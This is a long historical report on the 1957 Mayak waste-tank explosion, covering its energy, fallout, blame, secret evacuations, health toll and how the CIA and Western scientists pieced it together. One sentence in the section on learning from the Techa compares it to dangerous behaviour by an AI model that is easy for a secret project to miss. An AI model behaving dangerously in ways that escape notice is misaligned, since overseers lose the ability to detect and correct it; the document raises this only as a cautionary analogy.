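The cloud reportedly rose about one kilometre, which weakly favours the low estimates of the explosion's energy. Cloud height grows so slowly with energy that a modest error in judging it by eye would change the energy estimate severalfold. Korniushko also gives a range of 8 to 170 tonnes for modern estimates based on damage to nearby buildings.

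Part of the disagreement comes from the mass of salt. If the 70 to 80 tonnes in the tank were all dry salt, the formula gives 6 to 11 tonnes of TNT, close to the estimate of 5 to 10. The proportions of nitrate and acetate also matter. The concentrations reported for the waste imply an x of only about 1.2 to 1.6, below the range of the formula, unless later processing removed some of the acetate. The plant did distil acetic acid out of part of its waste for reuse. With so much acetate as fuel, nitrate could in principle lose all its oxygen and turn into nitrogen gas. Standard chemical data put the heat of that reaction at about 3,000 kilojoules per kilogram, nearly five times what the samples released. Thirty tonnes of salt would then be equivalent to about 20 tonnes of TNT, and 80 tonnes to about 50.

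A real explosion would not reach this theoretical maximum. The commission's figure of 25 to 29 tonnes is possible, but it is hard to see how these salts could have produced 70 tonnes or more. A reasonable range is 3 to 30 tonnes.

### What came out

Nearly all of the tank's contents, about 20 MCi (740 PBq), escaped. About 18 MCi fell on the site and its surroundings, mostly within five kilometres and as coarse particles. The wind carried the other 2 MCi (74 PBq) to the north-north-east, where it formed the East Urals Radioactive Trace. Strontium-90 and its decay product made up only about 5 per cent of the activity, but they outlasted most of the rest. The release contained little caesium because chemists had already removed most of it from the waste.

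Василенко, Аладова and colleagues (2019) used Mayak's archives to reconstruct conditions on the site in *Авария 1957 года*. The day after the explosion, instruments near the tanks showed between 360 and 1,000 roentgens an hour. At roughly 0.01 gray to the body per roentgen of gamma rays, anyone standing there could have received a fatal dose in about an hour.

The first official Soviet figure was much lower. In June 1989 the news agency Tass put the discharge at around 2 million curies, compared with 50 million for Chernobyl, according to Deseret News' *USSR Admits '57 N-Blast at Weapons Plant*. The 2 million figure matches the part that left the site and omits the nine tenths that stayed there.

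### What Mayak's staff knew beforehand

Waste tanks at the plant had failed years before the explosion. *Радиационные аварии на Южном Урале (1949-1967 гг.) и их последствия* (Сойфер, Дегтева and colleagues) traces some of the worst contamination of the Techa to an earlier set of tanks, which overflowed, leaked and corroded in 1950 and 1951. Cooling water carried part of their contents into the river, and the plant recognised these "wild discharges" only in the autumn of 1951. A team under A. P. Aleksandrov, one of the project's senior physicists, had surveyed the river that summer, so senior people in the project had reason to know that a tank could fail without its operators noticing.

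The people who worked on the new tanks could see the warning signs, which included dead instruments, broken seals, and radioactive cooling water that the site had too little capacity to clean. Cooling the tanks only part of the time changed how the whole site ran, so the managers of the separation plant must at least have known about it. The specialists who did the calculation learned that tank 14 had lost its heat exchanger. None of these accounts describes a report to the ministry in Moscow or an attempt to hide the fault from it.

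So concealment from superiors may have had little to do with the explosion. If the specialists believed their calculation, they had no bad news to hide and could only have reported to Moscow that the tank was safe. That report would have helped only if it reached someone able to check the calculation. The ministry, whose leadership had only just settled, was poorly placed to do this, but the check was easy. Kabakchi and colleagues point out that a fairly simple experiment shows how the dry salts behave, and that designers can do such work before a dangerous plant starts up. Mayak had a laboratory that could have done the experiment, but its chemists did not confirm that the salts would explode until after the accident.

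Brown writes that the plant also had no plan for a nuclear emergency, and that its leaders were in Moscow when the tank exploded and were later found at the circus there.

### Who took the blame

A commission of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran Mayak, reported on 11 October, 12 days after the explosion. It concluded that the tank had not received enough cooling, so its contents heated up and reacted. Yefim Slavsky, the minister, passed the findings to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. He named the head and the chief engineer of the separation plant as the main culprits, for a gross violation of the rules on storing radioactive solutions. Mayak's director, M. A. Demyanovich, took responsibility and lost his post, a mild penalty compared with what managers had feared under Beria.

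The commission identified the physical cause correctly and reported it truthfully to the country's rulers. It may also have been right that the operators broke the rules. In *Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (2013), Batorshin and Mokrov, both on Mayak's staff, still blame technical failures together with a violation of the cooling regime. Vasilenko and colleagues, however, mention only technical faults in the cooling system.

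But Slavsky mainly blamed the managers and passed over the conditions they worked in. They had not designed the heat exchanger that could not be repaired, the instruments that could not be reached, or the tanks that floated and broke their own pipes. The plant's purpose was to make plutonium quickly, and taking tanks out of use to rebuild them would have slowed production. The ministry shared responsibility for the design and production targets, and Slavsky himself had helped run Mayak in its first years. A commission from outside the ministry would have been freer to ask about the design and targets, but the project's secrecy made one unlikely.

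The engineers, at least, treated the accident as more than a matter of disobedience. After the explosion they changed how they precipitated the waste, and they later stored it in compounds that barely dissolve in water, in better-designed tanks. Production continued throughout. According to Сойфер and colleagues, by 1990 the tanks at Mayak held 823 MCi of high-level waste, about 40 times as much as had been in tank 14.

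## How was the explosion hidden from the people it affected?

Soviet leaders had an explanation of the explosion within weeks, but the people who lived under the cloud did not get one until 1989. In the meantime, officials ordered them to leave their homes, bury their crops or keep off certain fields, without telling them why.

### The first night

The tank exploded on a Sunday afternoon, and the wind carried the cloud across Mayak's own site first. Vasilenko and colleagues count about 5,100 people in its path, of whom only 228 were plant workers on shift. Nearly all the others lived in a military camp and a prison camp about three kilometres from the tank: 3,115 soldiers who worked as builders, 730 guard troops and 1,002 prisoners.

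Alarms went off in every room of a reactor plant under the cloud. The staff who measured radiation reported the sharp rise to the duty dispatcher, and the plant called in senior staff. During the night they measured dose rates across the site, restricted traffic, stopped construction and took sentries off the contaminated strip. Mayak's specialists took readings along the cloud's track, up to 105 kilometres from the tank. The fallout had finished settling by about three in the morning, so by 30 September the plant knew roughly where it lay.

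The soldiers and prisoners had no dosimeters, masks or information about what had happened. The plant finished moving them to clean ground on 30 September, so Brown's statement that the prisoners stayed in their barracks can be true only of the first night. The dose rate in the two camps that day was 15 to 18 roentgens an hour. Researchers later calculated average doses of 107 roentgens (about one gray) for the soldiers who worked as builders, 79 for the prisoners, and 100 to 150 for ten sentries. At the measured rate, a person would receive 107 roentgens in six or seven hours in the open, or more slowly in barracks, so the soldiers probably stayed where they were for most of the night. The workers on shift, behind thick walls, received at most 1.5 roentgens.

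People outside the site noticed bluish-violet colours in the sky late that afternoon. According to Rabl's account on the Environment & Society Portal, the regional press speculated that they were polar lights, unusually far south. Rabl gives neither the newspaper's name nor the date, so it is hard to tell whether a censor supplied the explanation or a journalist guessed. A guess is quite possible, because the Sun was near the peak of an exceptionally active cycle in the autumn of 1957, and polar lights reach lower latitudes at such times.

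### The closed city

People, vehicles and wind soon carried contamination towards Mayak's town. According to Brown, workers there had heard rumours and seen the fallout come down, and in the following months 3,000 of them left their well-paid secret jobs. The managers spent 11 million roubles on a campaign assuring residents that the town was safe. Guards at the town's gates turned back contaminated vehicles and refused entry to soldiers and temporary clean-up workers, so the people who did much of the dirtiest work could not bring contamination to the residents the plant most wanted to keep. Resignations stopped, and some of those who had left asked to return after seeing the empty shops outside.

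The townspeople knew little more than the villagers did, but they could resign, and the plant could not easily replace them. That gave the managers a reason to protect them. The villagers and prisoners had no such leverage.

### The removals

Villagers were bringing in the harvest when they heard the blast. They saw what Brown calls a "gray rain" and went on working. The next day soldiers in protective suits told them to bury the crop in pits. Men, women and children did so with bare hands and often bare feet. Monitors later measured dose rates of 400 microroentgens a second, or about 1.4 roentgens an hour, in several villages.

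On 2 October the authorities approved an emergency programme to evacuate the nearest villages, check food and fodder, replace contaminated supplies, map the strontium-90 and close off the most contaminated land. The 1,100 residents of Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaevo left within 7 to 14 days. Officials had them wash and change their clothes, and gave them new housing. Workers then demolished the old houses and killed and buried the livestock on the spot. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova (2025), who studied how long the removals took, report that the authorities also partly evacuated a fourth village, Kirpichiki, in the same fortnight.

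Everybody else waited. The first map of the contamination was ready on 25 January 1958, and the authorities set 2 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre as the limit for safe residence. The table combines each group's average dose, from Сойфер and colleagues, with estimates of how much of the potential dose the move prevented, from *Comparative analysis of medical and dosimetric consequences* (Akleyev, Degteva and Krestinina, 2020).

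| Time of removal | People | Average dose received | Share of potential dose avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | 1,100, from three villages | 0.57 Sv | 94% |
| About 250 days | 2,280, from seven villages | 0.17 Sv | 41% |
| 330 to 670 days | 8,300, from 12 villages | About 0.06 Sv | 34% falling to 10% |

If 0.57 sievert was 6 per cent of what the nearest villagers would have received by staying, the full dose would have been about 9 sieverts, enough to kill many of them if they had received it quickly. Moving them therefore prevented about 10,000 person-sieverts (the dose prevented per person, multiplied by the number of people), compared with about 270 for the second group and at most 260 for the third. So about 95 per cent of the benefit came from moving three villages in the first fortnight. This rough calculation assumes that the villagers would otherwise have stayed for decades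 and kept eating local food, but the difference between the groups is too large for that to matter much.

Moving people quickly mattered because most of the fallout was cerium-144 and zirconium-95, which decay quickly. By the second summer these isotopes had delivered most of the dose, and Akleyev, Degteva and Krestinina conclude that moving people so late was poorly justified and may have made their lives worse. The authorities had waited partly because they had nowhere to put people. Population records suggest that the planned removals ended only in 1960.

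The orders came without any official statement. Rabl writes that everybody could work out that there had been a major accident at Mayak. This is believable, since people in the district already knew of sickness along the Techa. But families could not tell from this which meadows to avoid.

### What the silence added

Food inspectors began work in the autumn of 1957 without any limits to enforce. On 7 May 1958 the authorities approved provisional limits, which allowed a person to take in 52,000 becquerels of strontium-90 a year. Mayak's laboratory was the only one in the Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk regions that could measure radioactivity in food. In two years the inspectors removed 130 tonnes of grain and other crops, 240 tonnes of potatoes, 100 tonnes of meat and 70 tonnes of milk, about 2 or 3 per cent of the area's annual supply. People in some villages still took in more radioactivity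 than the limits allowed.

Reconstructed diets indicate how the delay affected radiation doses. On land with one curie of strontium-90 per square kilometre, a resident swallowed about 49,000 becquerels of cerium-144 in all, 64 per cent of it before May 1958. Cerium mainly irradiates the gut as it passes through. Strontium-90 stays in bone, and residents swallowed only about a tenth of their total up to 1980 before May 1958. Earlier limits on contaminated food would therefore have done most to reduce the dose to the gut. To reduce the dose to the bone marrow, officials had to keep people away from contaminated pasture, hay and milk for many years.

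In early 1958 officials closed 700 square kilometres to residents and farming and put police around it, but people went on using parts of it for grazing and hay. Russian researchers give two reasons: there was not enough clean pasture, and nobody had officially told people about the contamination. It is impossible to say how much each reason contributed. A family with no other hay might have cut it even if it had been warned. But other precautions would have been easy, such as keeping children away from the burial pits, covering the grain and washing after work in the fields, and officials could not recommend them convincingly without mentioning radiation.

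Measures worked better when they did not depend on the villagers' understanding, as with evacuation and the reorganisation of farms in 1963. That year the authorities banned growing grain and vegetables, limited milk production, and merged small farms into large ones that specialised in meat. Strontium-90 in the milk from these farms fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level.

### The clean-up workers

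About 38,500 people took part in cleaning up Mayak's site between 1957 and 1959, a figure that includes those caught by the cloud on the first day. Before the archives opened, Сойфер and colleagues had only spoken estimates of about 20,000 and doubted that anyone could establish the true number. The workforce included the plant's staff and about 20,000 military and civilian builders. They dumped 93,500 cubic metres of clean soil around the tanks, driving on it to keep their machines off the contaminated ground, and scraped and washed the roads. By the end of March 1958 the dose rate near the tanks had fallen to a five-hundredth of its original level.

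The ministry allowed high doses. The normal limit was 0.05 roentgen a day, but an order raised it to 0.8 for the three worst-affected plants. In October 1957, 816 of the 1,704 monitored workers at the separation plant exceeded the raised limit. When people reached 25 roentgens, managers moved civilians to clean work and sent soldiers home. About 10,500 people received between 25 and 30 roentgens, and a few came close to 100.

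The plant's dose records were incomplete. Workers collected their dosimeters in the changing room, so the badges missed the radiation they received while walking to work across contaminated ground. At one reactor plant, where the staff crossed the middle of the Trace on every shift, the walk added an estimated 3.3 roentgens in the last three months of 1957, while their badges recorded an average of 2.7. About a third of the builders had no recorded dose.

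Сойфер and colleagues report that the authorities also forbade doctors to tell Mayak's workers that they had chronic radiation sickness. The doctors wrote the diagnosis in code, and researchers later used those records to count about 1,500 cases, most of them caused by exposure in the plant's first years. Василенко and colleagues report only a few cases among the clean-up workers under medical observation in the closed city, a group that excludes the soldiers who had been sent home.

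### The reserve and the unpublished science

The state eventually turned the most contaminated part of the Trace, next to Mayak, into a nature reserve where it allowed only scientific work. This gave the authorities a reason to keep people out that did not involve the explosion. The soil in the reserve held 100 to 600 curies of strontium-90 per square kilometre. Scientists used the land to study how strontium moves through soil, plants and animals and how to grow food that was safe to eat. Brown writes that they wanted to learn how to survive a nuclear war.

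The research was serious, but few people could use it. Doctors and scientists at the Chelyabinsk institute that followed the villagers drew their first general conclusions in 1975 but could not publish them openly until 1990. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, officials with access to the secret work could use it, and Brown says it proved valuable. Farmers and local doctors around Chernobyl could not have read it, and foreign scientists could not have checked it.

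### How many people died?

The Soviet authorities published no count of deaths, so rumours spread instead. The figure of 200 or more early deaths is still widely repeated. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* (1989) mentions a secret CIA file, released in 1977, in which Soviet sources said that hundreds had died.

The villagers' medical records contain no cases of acute radiation sickness. Doctors from Mayak's hospital examined the residents of the three nearest villages in the first days and weeks, and within ten months specialists examined another 2,055 people from seven other villages. They found lower average counts of white blood cells and platelets, which recovered within a few years. The absence of acute sickness is credible because the average dose, 0.57 sievert, was below the level that usually causes it and far below a lethal one. But the examinations were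 piecemeal, the doctors did not know the doses, and they had no proper comparison groups at the time.

Most importantly, those examinations covered villagers, while soldiers and prisoners received the highest doses. An average dose of one gray would have made some of the 3,115 soldiers ill. Brown writes of several dozen people with radiation poisoning in the local hospital, who may well have been among these soldiers. But one gray rarely kills within weeks. A few people who spent the night outdoors could have died early, but 200 early deaths would require much higher doses than anyone has calculated.

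Cancer can take decades to appear. Researchers in Chelyabinsk followed 21,427 villagers from 1957 to 2006 and recorded 1,039 deaths from solid cancers, about 26 of which they attributed to radiation. They found an excess relative risk of 0.057 per 100 milligrays, with an interval from 0.001, barely above zero, to 0.125. The trend depends entirely on the few people with the highest doses, and only 6 per cent of the group received more than 100 milligrays. By 2006 the researchers had lost track of over a third of the group, mostly through migration.

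Silkin, Krestinina and Akleyev (2022), in *East Ural Radioactive Trace*, extended the follow-up to 2014 and counted 1,294 cancer deaths among the villagers. The risk was almost unchanged, at 0.05 per 100 milligrays, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.11. When they left out the 2,055 people who had already been exposed to radiation while living on the Techa river, the result was no longer statistically significant. The river may have caused most of the apparent effect, or the remaining group may have been too small, and its doses too low, to show a real one. The explosion probably caused tens of cancer deaths among the villagers, but the number could be close to zero.

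The people on the site received far more radiation than the villagers. Василенко and colleagues put the combined dose of those caught by the cloud and those who cleaned up at about 820,000 person-roentgens, or roughly 8,000 person-sieverts. The combined dose for 21,014 of the villagers was 340 person-sieverts. If every 10 person-sieverts causes one cancer death, as Cochran and colleagues assume, the villagers' dose would cause about 34 deaths, close to what the cohort study found, and the dose on the site would cause about 800 among the soldiers, prisoners and workers. The total would be lower if slow exposure does only half as much harm, though more than half of the dose on the site came within hours on the first night. The estimate could be several times too high or too low. Even so, most of the deaths probably occurred among people the study of the villagers leaves out. Many of them were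 conscripts who went home with no reason to connect a later cancer with a few hours in the Urals.

### Did the programme learn from the Techa?

Akleyev, Degteva and Krestinina compared how well the state had protected the two groups of villagers and concluded that protection was far more effective after the explosion.

| | Techa villages | Trace villages |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity released to the area | About 115 PBq over seven years | About 74 PBq in one day |
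| First removals | Several years after the releases began | 7 to 14 days |
| First medical examinations | 1951 | Within days |
| Average dose to bone marrow | 0.43 Gy | 0.12 Gy |
| Average dose to stomach | 0.04 Gy | 0.03 Gy |
| Total dose in the group | 2,980 person-sieverts | 340 person-sieverts |
| Diagnoses of chronic radiation syndrome | 940 | None |

Much of the difference between the Techa villagers and the people on the Trace came from how they were exposed, not from protection. The villagers drank strontium for years, while the people on the Trace took in a smaller amount through food. The cloud also passed in hours, in a steady wind. Stomach doses were similar in the two groups, which suggests that the route by which strontium reached the body matters more than the final totals imply. The early evacuation prevented 94 per cent of the dose, which is better evidence of the state's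 response.

All three researchers work at a state institute, the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine, and its parent agency paid for the study. Outsiders cannot easily check the study's claims about what doctors saw in secret examinations in 1957. But the researchers do criticize the state's response, describing the measures on the Techa as late, incomplete and ineffective, and the late removals from the Trace as poorly justified. Tryapitsyna and Kravtsova, who also had state funding, found that planned removals were completed an average of 1.4 years after the order on the Trace and 3.6 years after it on the river.

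The programme did respond faster to the explosion than it had to the contamination of the Techa river, and experience probably helped. By 1957 Mayak had trained dosimetrists, portable instruments and doctors who had treated radiation sickness for years. But the explosion was also far harder to overlook. It set off alarms and left a prison camp too radioactive to live in, whereas waste had flowed down the Techa for more than two years before a survey showed how far it had spread. Dangerous behaviour by an AI model could be obvious, like the explosion, or easy to miss, like the river contamination, and a fast response to the obvious kind is weak evidence that a secret project would notice the other.

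The state also simply failed to learn from experience. It had known since 1951 that strontium was getting into the food of villagers near Mayak, yet six years later it had no limit for strontium in food and no laboratory outside the plant to test for it. It had also seen Techa villagers ignore fences and bans that nobody had explained to them. In 1958 it put police around the closed land on the Trace, again without explanation, and people went in anyway to cut hay.

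## How did the outside world find out?

News of the explosion reached western Europe in less than seven months, though in garbled form. On 13 April 1958 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende*, relying on information from diplomats in Moscow, wrote that a "catastrophic accident" had forced the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear weapons tests. The New York Times carried the story the next day. The Soviet government had stopped testing in March 1958, but nothing revealed since links that decision to Mayak. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper wrote of a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and in 1962 a review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed report of a major reactor accident. Soran and Stillman collected these reports in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982).

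### What the CIA heard and saw

The CIA had better information. On 23 May 1958 it recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels World's Fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring. They said that people all over the Soviet Union knew of it. Some rumours put the number of deaths very high, but most people accepted a figure of several score.

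The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected this report and others in 1978, and its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces them. A report from March 1959 describes Kamensk-Uralsky, a city in the path of the cloud. Shops there stopped selling milk and meat. Fresh supplies came by train and lorry two days later, and the queues reminded people of the war. A few leading citizens wore small radiation counters, which angered other residents because they could not get them.

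In a report from February 1961, an informant who had worked in Chelyabinsk said they had heard in the spring of 1958 that waste from a plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas. The informant knew that inspectors checked peasants' food at the entrance to the Chelyabinsk market, and said the authorities had burned some villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. The informant dated the explosion to March 1958 and could not say whether it was nuclear or chemical.

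Within three and a half years the agency had reports of the right province, the right plant, the contamination and the removals, but it did not know the date or the cause. Several informants put the explosion in the spring of 1958, about half a year late, perhaps because that was when officials closed the contaminated land and prepared the larger removals. Other reports were much less reliable. Two from December 1961, which match nothing now known about Mayak, describe an explosion in April 1960 or May 1961, red dust that killed the leaves on the trees, and hospital patients whose skin was peeling off.

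The agency also had photographs. American U-2 spy planes flew over the Urals until May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk, and satellites then replaced them. In *A Nuclear Generator of Clouds*, Kiarszys (2021) studied satellite pictures from the 1960s and early 1970s and found hundreds of square kilometres of empty land, abandoned villages and diverted rivers. CIA analysts wrote reports on the photographs of the complex in 1964 and 1967. Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of what had happened. That is probably too strong, since a photograph can show that a village is empty but not whether its people left because of a river, a reactor or a waste tank.

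### An aside in a magazine

The accident became a public controversy in the West only in November 1976, when New Scientist published *Two decades of dissidence* by Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. The article explained how Soviet scientists had come to defy their government, and Medvedev (1976) cited the explosion as the event that made nuclear physicists side with geneticists against Lysenko. He wrote that buried reactor waste had overheated through nuclear reactions in 1958 and erupted "like a violent volcano", that the wind had carried the cloud hundreds of miles, and that hundreds of people had died.

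Medvedev had the year wrong, and the waste was in a cooled tank rather than a burial ground. He also placed the site near Blagoveshchensk, a town about 300 kilometres west of Mayak on the other side of the mountains. In December 1976 CIA analysts searched photographs of the area around Blagoveshchensk and found no waste site. Two months later an official at the US energy research agency wrote that the agency knew of no Soviet atomic installation near the town, though he suspected that Medvedev had mistaken the location. According to Time's *A Mysterious Wasteland*, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as "a figment of the imagination".

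Support came from Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel in 1972. In letters to the Jerusalem Post and The Times of London, he described driving between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960. About 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, a sign told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres and to drive at top speed. He saw "no villages, no towns, only the chimneys of destroyed houses". *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) dates the journey to 1961.

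Soran and Stillman wrote to Tumerman, who separated what he had seen from what he had heard. He had seen at least 100 to 150 square kilometres where people could not live, farm, fish or hunt. People in the region had told him that a nuclear explosion at a military plant near Kyshtym had killed or injured many, perhaps hundreds, but nobody knew what kind of explosion it was. His testimony was therefore strong evidence for an evacuated zone but weak evidence for its cause.

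### Reading the Soviet journals

Medvedev then tried to prove his story from Soviet publications. He reasoned that if the state had a large area of radioactive land, it would let biologists work there, and some of them would publish. He found more than 100 papers on how radioactive substances move through lakes, soils, plants and animals. The papers described the land as "experimentally contaminated" and did not mention the accident. He presented his case in *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals* (1979).

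Medvedev had also taken it to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the ecologist Stanley Auerbach and two colleagues, John Trabalka and Dean Eyman, repeated the search using at least 115 articles. Auerbach explained the inference to American regulators in May 1979. The NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) is the transcript.

The first step was to test the claim that the contamination was an experiment. Some soils held up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, or 3,400 curies per square kilometre, which is 1,700 times the limit that Soviet officials had set in 1958 for safe residence. A scientist might contaminate a plot 100 metres square to that level, which would take 34 curies. But the Oak Ridge group estimated that at least 25 square kilometres held a millicurie or more per square metre. That comes to at least 25,000 curies,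 far too much to spread on open country for an experiment on how plants take up strontium.

The animals and lakes showed how large the contaminated area was. One team had collected 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely and the team would have taken only part of the herd, so the contaminated land had to be extensive. The three lakes that recurred in the papers covered between about 4.5 and 20 square kilometres each. The fish also indicated large lakes, because only a sizeable lake could supply large predatory fish year after year.

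The researchers found the place by comparing the tree species, animals, soils and lakes in the papers with maps of Soviet plants and wildlife. Only one part of the country, in Chelyabinsk province, had the whole combination. One author had also accidentally named the province.

The date was harder to establish. The first papers, on lakes, described water with a lot of short-lived cerium-144, so the waste must have been only a year or two old when it escaped. Papers about the land followed in the mid-1960s and described contamination that was by then roughly a decade old. This pointed to the later 1950s, and the émigrés' accounts and CIA reports narrowed the date to the winter of 1957–58.

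The most informative figure was the ratio of strontium-90 to caesium-137. Splitting uranium produces about equal activities of the two, and they decay at nearly the same rate, so the ratio stays near one for decades. In the Soviet soils it was over 100. Something had removed the caesium, which meant that the material had passed through a chemical plant. Auerbach suggested that either a hot stage of processing had boiled the caesium off or chemists had extracted it to make radiation sources for sterilising food. Mayak's chemists had in fact extracted it.

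Medvedev did make a serious mistake. He calculated that one lake held a billion curies, using measurements from the lake and assuming that all the strontium in the surrounding country had drained into it and stayed there. Auerbach pointed out that all the Soviet reactors of the time could not have made that much. Water also flowed out of the lake, and his own estimate was 100,000 to a million curies. Even this was too high for fallout from the explosion, since the whole Trace received only about 50,000 curies of strontium-90. The plant may also have been putting waste directly into the lake, a possibility Auerbach raised.

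Medvedev's general picture was much more accurate. Kabakchi and colleagues report an early estimate, based on open publications, of at least 50 MCi over 400 to 900 square kilometres. The tank actually released about 20 MCi, and officials closed 700 square kilometres.

### The rival explanations

Many American specialists still rejected the idea that nuclear waste had exploded. In 1979 William Stratton, Danny Stillman and two colleagues from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, argued in the journal Science that fallout from a hydrogen bomb could account for the data. The Soviet test site at Novaya Zemlya was more than 1,000 miles to the north, but rain might have brought fallout down in one place. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* quotes their reasons for doubting Medvedev. The heat from a given quantity of waste was "known precisely", they wrote, and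 any designer would provide reliable means of removing it. They also found it hard to believe that so large an area could be contaminated for more than 20 years with so little discussion.

Their first argument got the physics of heat right but gave no evidence about whether anyone at Mayak would repair a broken heat exchanger. In the second, they underestimated Soviet secrecy. The missing caesium was evidence against the whole theory, because bomb fallout contains strontium and caesium in comparable amounts.

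In July 1980 the Oak Ridge group published *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* in Science. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes the group's view that the most likely cause was "the chemical explosion of high-level radioactive wastes". According to Kabakchi and colleagues, the group also worked out that the plant used an acetate process. In the group's scenario, the cooling or another safety system of a waste tank failed, the contents overheated, and either the nitrates reacted with the organic salts or ammonium nitrate detonated. This is very close to what happened, except that the Soviet process did not leave ammonium nitrate behind.

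Los Alamos returned to the subject in January 1982, when Stillman and Diane Soran wrote a report at the request of the US Department of Energy. They now accepted that the contaminated area existed, but they blamed years of careless practice. They argued that reactor cooling water had made the Techa radioactive, and that acid fumes from a 150-metre smokestack had killed the vegetation that Tumerman found missing. They identified the burned villages as those the authorities had cleared along the river, and suggested that the volcano-like explosion Medvedev described might have been builders blasting a hole for a reactor.

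The Techa part of this was true. They also guessed that the plant had poured liquid waste into a lake and that wind had spread the dried mud, which is roughly what happened at Lake Karachay in 1967. But the river could not explain the empty land on Tumerman's road, which began about 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, because the road crosses the Techa much nearer Chelyabinsk. For the dust, they relied on the red-dust story in the CIA's 1961 reports, but that story came from a town south of Chelyabinsk, and the Trace runs to the north. They also weakened their own conclusion by suggesting that ammonium nitrate in the dried mud could have exploded, since that would have been a waste accident.

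| Explanation | What later evidence confirmed | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions in buried waste (Medvedev, 1976) | Waste overheated and exploded; a cloud contaminated a large area and officials emptied villages | The reaction was chemical; the waste was in a tank; the place and year |
| Chemical explosion in stored waste (Trabalka and colleagues, 1980) | The cause, the cooling failure, the acetate process, the removal of caesium | The date by a few months; ammonium nitrate as a possible explosive |
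| Weapons fallout (Stratton and colleagues, 1979) | The contamination had come through the air | The source, and the belief that a tank would stay cool |
| Years of careless dumping (Soran and Stillman, 1982) | The state of the Techa; waste in a lake; wind-blown mud | No tank explosion; acid rain as the cause of the empty land |

The best explanation did not end the debate over the cause. An article in the journal Nuclear Safety in late 1982, *Russian Kyshtym incident*, rejected the idea that acid rain had devastated the area, but an editor's note listed five possible mechanisms, including weapons fallout and a nuclear explosion in a waste dump.

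### Why did the CIA keep quiet?

In September 1977 Richard Pollock of Critical Mass, an American citizens' group campaigning on energy, requested the CIA's files on the accident under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges US agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Ten weeks later the agency sent him 14 documents, three of them press items, and withheld 15 others. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reports the group's charge that the agency had kept the accident secret for nearly 20 years. According to Rabl, whose explanation many later writers repeat, the CIA did not want to harm the nuclear industry's image or prompt questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant, which had its own waste tanks.

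The best evidence for this is a CIA memorandum of 20 October 1978, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*. The agency's Nuclear Intelligence Panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct the stories in the press, but its scientific intelligence office advised the director against it. The office said Medvedev's writings were "undoubtedly based on events related to the Kyshtym accident" but greatly exaggerated, and had left the public believing in a massive waste explosion, which it called "a scientifically incredible event". It also warned that the agency could get "caught in the middle" of the intense American debate over nuclear power and the storage of radioactive waste. Nobody was then pressing the agency to release more.

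This shows that domestic nuclear politics influenced the decision in 1978, but not that the office wanted to protect the industry. The office wanted to keep the agency out of a quarrel, and it sincerely thought that waste could not explode in this way. The memorandum calls the event a "nuclear reactor accident", so publishing the agency's version would have helped defenders of American waste tanks and embarrassed the builders of reactors. That version was also wrong about the cause.

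The reports from 1958 to 1961 don't mention the American nuclear industry. They came from informants, and the CIA normally kept such material secret whatever its subject. When it withheld the 15 documents in 1977, it cited classification, the protection of intelligence sources and personal privacy. The law allows withholding on those grounds, so the agency would have cited them even if it had another motive. On the present evidence, ordinary secrecy best explains the first 18 years of silence, and a wish to avoid controversy explains the advice of 1978. The withheld documents might change that conclusion.

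The Department of Energy had a more direct interest, since it ran Hanford. In January 1978 its under secretary, Dale Myers, told the congressman Morris Udall that the department had "been unable to conceive of a credible accident" caused by exploding waste. He admitted that the department had no concrete information about Soviet practice and assumed it was similar to American practice. Four years later, when the department commissioned the Los Alamos report, Soran and Stillman noted that Medvedev's claims bore heavily on waste disposal in the United States. But Oak Ridge was also the department's laboratory, and it published the right answer in Science. The department's officials had an incentive to believe that waste was safe, and their engineers' confidence gave them a respectable reason to believe it, but they did not suppress the evidence against it.

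### The admission

In 1978, a US team visiting to discuss reactor safety also asked its Soviet hosts about the accident and showed them a newspaper article about it. The officials replied that they knew nothing about the accident and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power stations. Some may have been telling the truth, because the ministry that ran Mayak kept its affairs secret from the rest of the government.

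The Soviet Union admitted the accident in June 1989. Boris Nikipelov, a first deputy minister, told a press conference that a "chemical explosion" had occurred near the town of Kasli in 1957, when a tank of radioactive waste blew up at an atomic weapons plant. According to the Los Angeles Times, the news agency Tass, reporting his words, described a radioactive trail 105 kilometres long and 8 to 9 wide and said that there had been no casualties. Tass explained the long silence by saying that the accident had happened at a military plant.

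That reason explains why the Soviet Union hid the plant in 1957, but it is a poor explanation for hiding the accident after 1977. By then, foreign newspapers had named Kyshtym, American satellites had photographed the site for years, and the people who still didn't know about the accident were mainly Soviet citizens.

The statement was also misleading in places. Tass counted only the radioactivity that had left the site, and it said the authorities had "urgently evacuated" more than 10,000 people, though most of them had waited eight months or more to be moved.

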